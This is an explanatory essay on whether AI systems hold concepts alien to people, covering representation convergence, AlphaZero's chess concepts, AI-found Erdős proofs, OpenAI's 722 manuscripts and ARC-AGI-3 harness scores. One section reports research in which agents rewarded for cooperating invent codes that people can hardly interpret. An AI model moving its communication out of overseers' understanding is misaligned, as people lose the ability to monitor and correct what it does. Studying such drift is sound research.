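If some ideas are hard for any thinker to avoid, machines will probably share them with us. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, made this case about extraterrestrials in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He predicted that we could talk to intelligent aliens if they were willing to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours. He called his arguments very weak, but the main one includes an experiment.

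Minsky's first argument is that all problem-solvers have limited space, time and materials, so they need ways to represent objects, causes and goals. He considers the objection that aliens might perceive whole scenes at once, without dividing them into things. He replies that a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2^50) combinations, so a creature that attended to all of them would never see the same thing twice and could learn nothing from experience. Dividing the scene into objects makes some combinations predictable.

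Minsky's second argument, which he calls sparseness, is that some simple ideas have no near neighbours. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the simplest possible computer programs one by one, in the form that Turing had described in 1936. Among the first few thousand, many stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops. All the programs that did anything interesting repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer, which is a rudimentary form of counting. A mind that develops by trying out simple processes would probably find counting long before any alternative.

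It is also hard to make a small change to arithmetic. If someone removes 4 and makes 2 + 2 equal 5, then 5 must be even, and so must 7 and 9. Once the system is consistent, its numbers are just the old ones with new names. If 139 and 145 are instead treated as the same number, their difference, 6, must be zero, so 4 + 5 equals 3. Mathematicians use such systems, but a shepherd could not use this one to count the sheep after combining flocks of four and five.

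This argument suggests that aliens would agree with us about what 36 + 59 is, but not that they would work it out as we do. Trained networks, for example, have added numbers by a method like rotating a hand around a clock face, and by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit. In Marr's terms, sparseness makes different minds likely to solve some of the same problems, but not necessarily with the same algorithm. Minsky also limits his conclusion to fairly early stages of mental development, and accepts that beings far more developed than us might have concerns we couldn't understand.

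He comes close to Davidson on one point. Asked whether storms or stones might be intelligent in some other way, he answers that it makes no sense to call them intelligent if nobody can say how their intelligence resembles ours.

### Do trained models converge?

Researchers can study convergence in AI models directly by training several models separately and comparing them. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. As Pierucci and colleagues summarise it, the hypothesis is that models' representations tend towards one shared statistical picture of reality as the models become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Models would then resemble each other because they all represent the same world.

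Researchers can test whether two networks represent things similarly by giving both the same items and comparing the distances between the resulting activations within each network. They can't compare the activations number by number, because a unit in one network has no fixed counterpart in the other. If an image model and a language model both place "cat" closer to "dog" than to "lorry", their representations of those three items are similar in that respect, however different the numbers are. Comparisons over thousands of items give a similarity score.

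The score can depend on the models' size as well as on what they have learned. When Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for this, the evidence that models converge on one overall picture became much weaker. The models still matched on neighbourhoods, meaning which items lie closest to which. Similarly, two hand-drawn maps can both place each village beside the right villages but show the country with different shapes. The researchers named this more modest claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

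Even complete agreement among models would not show that people could understand them. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models trained separately could both learn a distinction for which people have no concept. The universal representation hypothesis, however, predicts that features shared by many networks are especially likely to match activity in human brains. If it is correct, features peculiar to one network are a better place to look for anything people would not recognise.

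Another way to compare models with people is to ask both which of three things is the odd one out. Given a lemon, a banana and a tennis ball, a person might reject the ball because it isn't a fruit, or the banana because it isn't round. A model that usually rejected the lemon would be sorting by something less obvious. Agreement over many such trios would suggest that a model groups everyday things much as people do. However, whoever designs the test will choose things that people already tell apart, so a model could give the same answers as people and still make other distinctions that the test doesn't cover.

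A simpler reason to expect overlap between language models and people is that the models learn from human writing. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, but say the overlap could shrink when developers reward AI agents for working together, because the agents then need only understand each other. Kottur and colleagues found that agents can invent codes that work almost perfectly for them but that people can hardly interpret. When Lee, Cho and Kiela took agents that communicated in human language and rewarded them only for success at a task, their language drifted away from ordinary usage. An opaque code may still express familiar ideas. The further suggestion that the agents' concepts would also drift has some support from communication games, in which the messages agents exchange can change how they represent what they perceive.

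### Counting the possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues propose xeno-representations, which would be alien in the strongest sense because they would track things for which people have no adequate concept. An unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas, such as a mermaid, does not qualify, because anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand it.

They imagine a pattern that activates for a broken promise made in bad faith, a piece of music that avoids its expected final chord, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that alters a program's result. "A surprise that makes one revise an expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the pattern might represent something more exact. All their examples are hypothetical, and they do not claim to have found a xeno-representation.

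They do offer a mathematical argument that such things could exist. A layer of ten units, each either on or off, has 2^10, or 1,024, possible states. Drawing a distinction means choosing which of these states belong together, and there are 2^1,024, or about 1.8 × 10^308, ways to choose. An interrogator of Block's machine could type only about 5 × 10^147 different messages of 100 characters, so nearly all of these distinctions are impossible to describe in a message of that length.

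If the number of states is finite, one can describe any group of them by listing its members. The cardinality argument treats activations as exact real numbers, which makes the number of states infinite, so this is no longer always possible. The argument then relies on a theorem by Georg Cantor. Suppose that someone lists all the finite descriptions of groups of states, d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and picks a different state to go with each, z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. They can then form a new group that includes z₁ exactly when the group that d₁ describes leaves it out, z₂ exactly when the group that d₂ describes leaves it out, and so on. The new group differs from every group on the list in at least one state, so none of the descriptions fits it.

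The recipe describes the new group only in a richer language, one that can refer to the whole list. The same recipe, applied to that language, would produce another group that cannot be described in it.

As Pierucci and colleagues say, none of this is evidence that models use indescribable distinctions. Most of the possible groups are arbitrary, and nothing in the model corresponds to them. The calculation for ten units would apply equally to ten light switches, which have no concepts at all. Experiments are needed to find out whether any of the patterns that a model does use lie beyond human concepts.

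The strict form of the argument seems to have even less bearing on real models. A model's weights and code are a finite description, though a very long one. Anyone who has them can pick out a pattern exactly by describing it as "the states in which this quantity is above 0.5". So every distinction that a real model computes has a finite description. There may still be no description that a person can understand, just as a complete explanation did not help the girl at the chessboard.

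People can also have a concept without being able to describe it. Most people can recognise a friend's walk from across a street, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. People may therefore be able to make a distinction that nobody can put into words.

Pierucci and colleagues also ask why interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts if so many others are possible. They compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of extraterrestrials in such a large universe. They answer that the search methods favour concepts with human labels, which is a fair criticism. But models might also contain mostly familiar concepts because they learned from human writing, and the findings so far fit either explanation.

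### Changing a pattern without understanding it

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish between designating a pattern (specifying which one is under study) and interpreting it. A set of coordinates or a procedure for finding the pattern is enough to designate it. They draw a parallel with research on sperm whales. Biologists have found that the whales' calls have structure in their rhythm and tempo and vary with context, although much about their function remains unknown.

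One proposal describes three signs of a real xeno-representation. First, researchers can repeatedly find the same pattern in the model across a defined range of contexts. Second, changing the pattern affects what the model computes or does. Third, attempts to interpret it give weak or inconsistent results, even though the pattern stays stable.

The test for the second sign is the kind of change that made Claude answer "Rugby". In symbols, researchers look for

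P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)).

Z is the strength of the pattern, z is its usual value in that context, and δ is how much the researchers change it. The word "do" means that they set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. Y is any result they can measure, even one as odd as whether the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a". If increasing Z makes this result more common, and equally large changes in random directions do not, the pattern probably affects it.

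Someone who tries thousands of patterns and thousands of possible results will find some striking connections by chance. Pierucci and colleagues therefore recommend looking for candidates in one set of data and testing them on another, with the procedure fixed in advance. The strength of the evidence can then be expressed as a Bayes factor:

P(data | the pattern has a specific effect) / P(data | any disturbance would do the same)

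A value of 20 means that the results are 20 times as probable if changing this pattern in particular makes a difference.

When researchers remove a pattern, they also have to justify the value they replace it with, because zero may not be a normal value for that pattern. A pattern can also be easy to interpret without being important. In experiments with artificial languages, Menon and colleagues found features that matched something recognisable in the input but had little influence on what the model did.

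Researchers could then find out which other patterns lie close to the mysterious one, which inputs activate it and which changes leave it intact. They might learn enough to predict what the model will do and still be unable to say what the pattern stands for.

### No human concept, or none found yet?

The third sign is the weak point of the proposal, because people can fail to interpret a pattern for many reasons. The pattern may be a mixture of familiar features that researchers have not separated. Their tools may be unable to express it, as when a lens limited to single words is used on an idea that takes a whole sentence. Or nobody may have tried for long enough. In all these cases, the pattern would show the three signs even though people could understand it.

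One of Pierucci and colleagues' hypothetical examples, Echoid, blurs the distinction between human and non-human concepts. In it, activating a pattern makes words far apart in a text more likely to share some feature of spelling. They note that people could describe this regularity completely. It would be a strange thing for a model to track, but anyone who read the description would have the concept.

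A better test is whether people can learn the distinction. Researchers could show volunteers many cases in which the pattern is active and many in which it isn't, then ask them to sort new cases. Volunteers who sorted them well would have at least a working grasp of the distinction, even if they had no word for it. Researchers have already used examples to teach chess grandmasters some of a machine's concepts.

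If the volunteers fail, the way they fail may suggest why. If they can follow any one step of an explanation but lose track of the whole, their trouble resembles that of Edward's chess player, and pencil and paper or a computer might help. Whether we should then say that people can grasp the distinction depends on how much help we allow. Nagel would not count a person with greatly enhanced mental powers as one of us, but a person with a notebook surely is. If no amount of help with memory works, and people from different backgrounds all make the same mistakes, a built-in bias of the kind McGinn describes becomes more likely.

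Even then, nobody would have proved that humans can't learn the distinction. A single person who learns it would refute that claim, but however many people fail, someone might still succeed later with better examples. Experiments can therefore make it more or less probable that no human could ever learn the distinction, but they can't prove it. They can show that a model uses a pattern and that nobody has yet explained it.

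Asking the machine would not by itself settle the matter. A model that understood both its own concepts and ours could report that one of its concepts had no human equivalent, just as we can say what McGinn's imaginary beings are missing. But we would need evidence beyond the model's word, as we would for Davidson's Saturnian, who claims to be translating a language that we can't read.

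## How have people come to recognise machine ideas they did not at first understand?

People can sometimes find out that a machine's idea is good before they understand it. In a game, they can see that the machine wins. In mathematics, a reader or a computer program can check each step of a proof without seeing why anyone would think of it. These checks give people a reason to study an odd idea instead of dismissing it.

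### Move 37

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo won, took Lee and the commentators completely by surprise, as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) recalls. People still discuss the move as an example of knowledge found only in a machine.

Winning the game doesn't prove that move 37 was good. A game of Go can last 200 moves or more, and AlphaGo might have won in spite of this one. If it had lost, people might now remember the move as a blunder. To judge the move, someone has to compare what could have followed from it with what could have followed from the alternatives. But the victory gave people a reason to make that comparison.

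### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Researchers have studied what people can learn from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search procedure uses these suggestions to explore how the game might continue.

People who analysed AlphaZero's games by hand noticed habits such as advancing the pawns near the edges of the board. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's network also encodes concepts that human players use. In both cases, people mostly found things they already had names for. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked.

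The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, which means it would score about 61% against the weaker one by the standard rating formula. The disagreements came from something AlphaZero had learned late in its training, so the idea behind them was unlikely to be simple.

For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it explored and rejected. They assumed that some concept was responsible for the choice, and that it corresponded to a direction in the network's activations. A direction here is a list of weights, v, with one weight for each number in a layer. If z⁺ is the list of activations at some point along the chosen line and z⁻ is the list at the same point along a rejected one, they looked for a v that satisfies

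v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 1, 4) on the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) would give 5 and 1, which satisfies the condition. A list of zeros would also satisfy it, but would represent nothing. The layer the researchers mainly used has 16,384 numbers, and a great many lists of weights would work. They chose the list with the smallest total, ignoring minus signs, because this tends to leave most weights at zero and so removes irrelevant information.

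Most of the resulting directions were useless, since many applied to only one position or matched something people already knew. The researchers therefore tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the concept mattered. They trained this version on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped it much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

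The researchers then tested the remaining concepts for novelty, using 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They ran both sets through the network and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original candidates. A concept that passes is rare in human games, but people may still know it and seldom have the chance to use it.

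### What four grandmasters learned

To test whether people could learn the concepts, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the best players in the world. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

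| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are based on 12 puzzles at each stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. The number of puzzles they solved therefore rose by five, three, two and one. Together they found 13 of 52 moves before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, where Black could drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king more exposed. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3, which looks more efficient but doesn't draw the pawn forward. In one possible continuation, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6. After seeing the calculations, the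 grandmaster, who had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson, called AlphaZero's bishop move clever. The grandmaster solved two of four puzzles after the lesson.

Every part of this plan was familiar to strong players, who often provoke a pawn into advancing and know that a queen sacrifice occasionally works. Schut and colleagues suggest that people miss such combinations because they use general rules, such as bringing the king to safety early, to decide which ideas are relevant. Nobody taught AlphaZero these rules. In another puzzle, it planned to push a pawn that helped shelter its own king, and the grandmaster called this "not natural".

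The results are encouraging, but only four players took part, and there was no comparison group. Some grandmasters should have attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing the calculations in between, or had lessons on unrelated positions instead. The second set might have been easier. Players could also have learned from the first set that the obvious move was usually wrong, which would have helped them without teaching them any particular concept. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

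The teaching failed at least once. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space rejected its move in a later puzzle on the same concept, because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn. We also can't tell from the study whether some concepts are impossible to teach, because the researchers had already discarded those that another network failed to learn.

### Erdős problem 1196

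The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and in 2026 AI systems solved several that had defeated people for decades. Problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The set {4, 6, 9} is primitive, for example, but {4, 6, 12} isn't, because 4 and 6 both divide 12. Each primitive set A has a score,

f(A) = the sum of 1/(a ln a) over every number a in A,

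where ln is the natural logarithm. The set {4, 6, 9} scores about 0.32. The set of all primes scores about 1.64, and no primitive set scores more, leaving aside the set {1}, for which the formula doesn't work.

In 1966, Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that the highest possible score falls towards 1 as the smallest number allowed in the set grows. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, note that the best earlier result, by Jared Lichtman, put the limit no higher than about 1.399.

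Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026. He didn't know the problem's history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, the model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up.

The idea is easiest to follow in the form that mathematicians later gave it. Start with a large number and keep dividing it by randomly chosen factors until you reach 1. Each number in this chain divides the one before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one number from the chain. Now suppose that for every n in the set, the chain passes through n with a probability of at least

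1/(M × n ln n),

where M is some fixed number. If we add up these probabilities over the whole set, we get at least f(A)/M. But the sum is also the average number of members of the set that the chain meets, which can't exceed 1. So f(A) can't exceed M. The remaining task is to find a way of choosing factors that brings M close to 1 when all the numbers in the set are large.

The new proof does this with the von Mangoldt function. At each step, the chain divides n by a prime factor p, or by a power of p that divides n, each with probability ln p / ln n. From 12, it has about a 28% chance of going to 6 (dividing by 2), the same chance of going to 3 (dividing by 4), and a 44% chance of going to 4 (dividing by 3). Earlier work on primitive sets had implicitly used a chain with no randomness, which always divides by the largest prime factor and so takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1.

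Mathematicians knew the formula behind the new chain well from related areas, but nobody had applied it to this type of problem. Terence Tao, one of the paper's eight authors, told Scientific American that earlier researchers "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one" (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*). Lichtman compared the discovery to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention" (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). Schut and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why grandmasters missed AlphaZero's plans.

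Price sent the proof to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it was unusual and alerted experts. Lichtman described the raw text as "quite poor" and said that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened the proof. Barreto used software from Math, Inc. to translate it into a form that a computer could check.

People were persuaded that the idea was valuable before the computer check was finished. Tao had already written on a forum for Erdős problems that the proof revealed a connection, which no one had described before, between the factors of whole numbers and the theory of random processes. Experts could judge the idea by reading the proof because they already knew the surrounding mathematics. They also found more uses for it. With further help from AI, Alexeev and colleagues used random chains to prove another conjecture from 1966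 and to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's own result about the primes.

It is hard to say how much of the idea, as people now understand it, came from the machine. Castelvecchi reports that people who had tried the problem first restated it in terms of probability. GPT-5.4 Pro kept to the original terms, and Tao explained that its solution linked the numbers to probability only implicitly. The random chains that make the proof easy to follow are therefore partly the mathematicians' work.

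People also built on an AI result announced in May 2026, which refuted a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and that mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

### What a proof checker guarantees

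Lean, the program that checked the proof of problem 1196, is a programming language in which a person or an AI system writes out definitions, a theorem and a proof. It accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, a few basic axioms and theorems it has already checked. Authors who want to leave a gap for later write "sorry" in its place. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten proofs by its model Astra, and Quartz (2026) reported that they contained no such gaps.

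This kind of check suits unfamiliar reasoning because Lean applies the same rules whether the author is a professor, an amateur or a language model. It accepts a valid step even if no mathematician would have thought of it.

But the guarantee covers only what the author wrote in Lean. Suppose someone working on problem 1196 defines a primitive set as one in which no member divides any member, when they should have written "any other member". Every number divides itself, so only the empty set would fit the definition. Its score is zero, and Lean would correctly accept a proof that no primitive set scores more than 1. Somebody who understands the problem has to read the definitions and the theorem to catch this mistake, but they don't have to read the proof.

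A checked proof may also explain very little. Lean would accept a proof that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 whether the proof carried out all 99 additions or paired the numbers from the two ends, but only the pairing proof helps a reader see why the same method works for other sums. Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, told Castelvecchi that people need to be involved because the goal of mathematics is to understand mathematical phenomena.

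Lean also cannot establish that an idea is new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, it had found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the problem list, didn't know about. Finding them was useful, but the ideas in them came from other mathematicians.

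### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results and come from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. An average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten groups, so readers of the rest have the finished arguments but no account of how the model found them.

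International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a claimed partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the manuscripts, but the group did not endorse the findings.

Errors appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA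 entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts found a significant error in the withdrawn papers.

Lean catches slips such as a wrong sign, but Infobae reported in late November that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. It is hard to estimate the number of errors from the three withdrawals, because people find errors only in the proofs they examine.

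The way the manuscripts are written makes them hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive on one point, noting that the papers he looked at gave other authors more credit.

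Price's proof was also badly written, and it came from an amateur. It succeeded because a few people who knew the subject were willing to work through it and spend weeks turning it into a paper. Mathematicians can't give hundreds of manuscripts that much attention at once, so a good idea in an unreadable paper might go unnoticed even if Lean has confirmed the theorem.

Asking another AI system to read the proofs may save time, but it is a much weaker check than Lean. When Lee asked ChatGPT about the release, it called at least one of the best-known results "a serious hallucination". That verdict could be wrong. Castelvecchi reports that language models miss many errors in proofs and also report some that aren't there.

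Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected OpenAI's model had posed some of the problems itself. These problems were very specific or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. That list would help people judge how often an unfamiliar argument from the model deserves their time.

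### Ideas that researchers are unlikely to have

Mathematicians came across the idea behind problem 1196 because an amateur happened to try it. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), Artiles and colleagues propose searching systematically for research directions like this one, which make sense but are unlikely to occur to people in the field.

Artiles and colleagues score each possible research direction on two scales. Coherence measures how well its parts fit together scientifically, and availability measures how likely a community of researchers is to think of it. They point out that a language model asked for research ideas usually produces ones that are coherent but also readily available. Combining topics at random gives ideas that nobody would have thought of, but mostly because they make no sense. They therefore search for directions with high coherence and low availability, estimating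 availability with a model that learns which ideas suit which authors.

Schut and colleagues' two filters worked in a similar way. One kept concepts that were useful to a student network, and the other kept those that were rare in human games. But AlphaZero's concepts came from a program already known to win, whereas a coherence score only estimates whether an idea is plausible. Plausible ideas are often false, so somebody still has to run the experiment.

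The score may also be least reliable for the most original ideas. If a model learns what is coherent from published research, it may give a low score to a correct idea that breaks with a field's habits. Researchers could test this by training such a system only on papers published before April 2026 and checking how highly it ranks the random chains used on problem 1196.

### When there is no outside check

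Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because claims about chess are much easier to verify than claims at the frontier of science or medicine. Doctors might have to wait ten years to learn whether an unusual treatment helped patients live longer. Nobody can replay an election or a recession to see whether different advice would have worked better. In such cases, people may struggle to tell a brilliant suggestion from a bad one, because both can look equally strange.

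People can still try to understand the suggestion and judge it on its merits, as Tao and Lichtman did with Price's proof. This works well in mathematics because a careful reader can identify a false step. But an argument for an unusual economic policy may depend on dozens of estimates that no one can show to be wrong. Readers could follow every sentence, come to see the policy as natural, and still have no good evidence that it would work.

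Teaching people the machine's concepts wouldn't solve this problem either. The grandmasters' scores measured how often they chose AlphaZero's move, which is a reasonable measure of progress only because AlphaZero had already proved stronger. If researchers repeated the experiment with a machine that gave political advice, higher scores would show that people had learned to agree with it, whether or not its advice was good.

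## Can reasoning be measured without taking people as the standard?

When the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, its moves were the standard they tried to match. In tests of AI systems, people are usually the standard. They may choose the tasks, supply the results that count as a good score, or decide which methods are acceptable. A test can depend on people in one of these ways but not the others.

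### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to compare AI systems with people. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to work out both by experimenting (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

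The games' designers assumed only what psychologists call core knowledge, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". This makes the games fairer to people from different cultures, but a mind with different starting assumptions might still find them much harder than people do.

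Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what the Foundation means when it says that people can solve 100% of the games. For many games, six or more of the ten testers succeeded.

People also set the scale. The baseline for a level, h, is roughly the median number of actions among the testers who completed it. A player who completes it in a actions scores

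(h/a)².

If the baseline is 10 actions, a player who takes 20 scores 25% and one who takes 100 scores 1%. Players get only a little extra credit for beating the baseline, so one who takes 5 actions scores no more than one who takes 8. Each game contributes a score of at most 100% to the average.

The Foundation wanted tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Such tasks are useful for finding what machines still lack. But they exclude any game that machines can solve and people can't, so they would not reveal an ability that only machines have.

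The score doesn't depend on the player's method. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra invented a compact notation for its notes, writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", for example, to plan changes to two coloured mechanisms. Few people would take notes like this, but Astra lost no marks for it.

### One model, two scores

The best model scored 0.5% when the games came out. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and carries out the actions it chooses. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories so that Astra could reuse earlier work.

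These were Astra's best results, and they came from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting it scored 62.7% on Standard and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, which TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out is 34 points above its best Standard score. Astra evidently had the ability to solve nearly all the games, but often couldn't use it when it had to rely on its own notes.

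OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar improvement in another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Sol's official score of 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

The human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move, so the Provider Adapter harness comes closer to the conditions they played under and is better for comparing models with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, because it treats every company's model alike. ARC Prize now reports results from both, and thinks a future AI with general intelligence should be able to manage with the Standard one.

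The Foundation had good reason to be wary of harnesses. In earlier tests, one built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. People can put so much of their own strategy into a harness that the model's score partly measures their intelligence.

Measuring efficiency in actions is also a choice, and measuring it in money would favour people over Astra. With the Provider Adapter at the highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but this scoring doesn't count thinking between actions, however long it takes. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, whereas the Foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

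### Ten human faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, is meant to cover a much wider range of abilities. It lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

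One proposal is to give a system the same tasks, under the same conditions, as a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each of ten faculties, the system's result would be the percentage of people it outperforms, and the ten results would form its profile.

Burnell and colleagues give two reasons for starting from human thinking. First, decades of research have produced tested accounts of how people think, and nobody has such accounts for machines. Second, a system that could do everything the human mind can do would be a historic milestone with countless uses, so it is worth knowing how far away such a system is. They accept that some human faculties may not matter in machines, and that machines are likely to have cognitive processes that people lack.

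This is a sensible way to find out whether machines can do what people do. The framework also assesses what a system accomplishes, whatever method it uses. But a percentile can't show how far a system exceeds the best person in the sample, and a profile of ten human faculties leaves out any faculty that only machines have.

The problem that produced Astra's two scores also affects the framework. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

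### A score over every possible environment

Shane Legg, who co-wrote the framework, had earlier tried to define intelligence without referring to people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he and Marcus Hutter define it informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They add that intelligence could result from abilities people don't have.

In their formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Almost any game or problem can take this form. For example, the agent might guess how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earn a reward of 1 if it is right. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head earns 0.5 per round on average. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, an intelligent agent should notice and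 start guessing two.

There are infinitely many possible environments, so Legg and Hutter can't simply average an agent's results over all of them. They give simpler environments more weight. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) sets out the resulting measure, which is meant for people, animals and machines alike:

intelligence of agent π = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

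V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra digit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there are only three environments: a coin game, a maze and a card game. Agent A gets a perfect score in the coin game and nothing in the other two, while agent B gets nothing in the coin game and a perfect score in the other two. On one computer, the shortest programs for the three environments are 0, 10 and 110, so K, the length of the shortest program, is 1, 2 and 3. On another computer, 0 runs the card game, 10 runs the maze and 110 runs the coin game.

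| | A's score | B's score | Weight on first computer | Weight on second computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Maze | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Card game | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

On the first computer, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. On the second, A scores 0.125 and B scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so B now ranks as more intelligent even though neither agent has changed.

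*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) credits Jan Leike and Hutter himself with the objection that the measure depends on the reference machine. This is the computer on which one measures the programs. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs with a translating program, so the values of K on the two can't differ by more than the translator's length. But a difference of only 10 binary digits changes a weight about a thousandfold.

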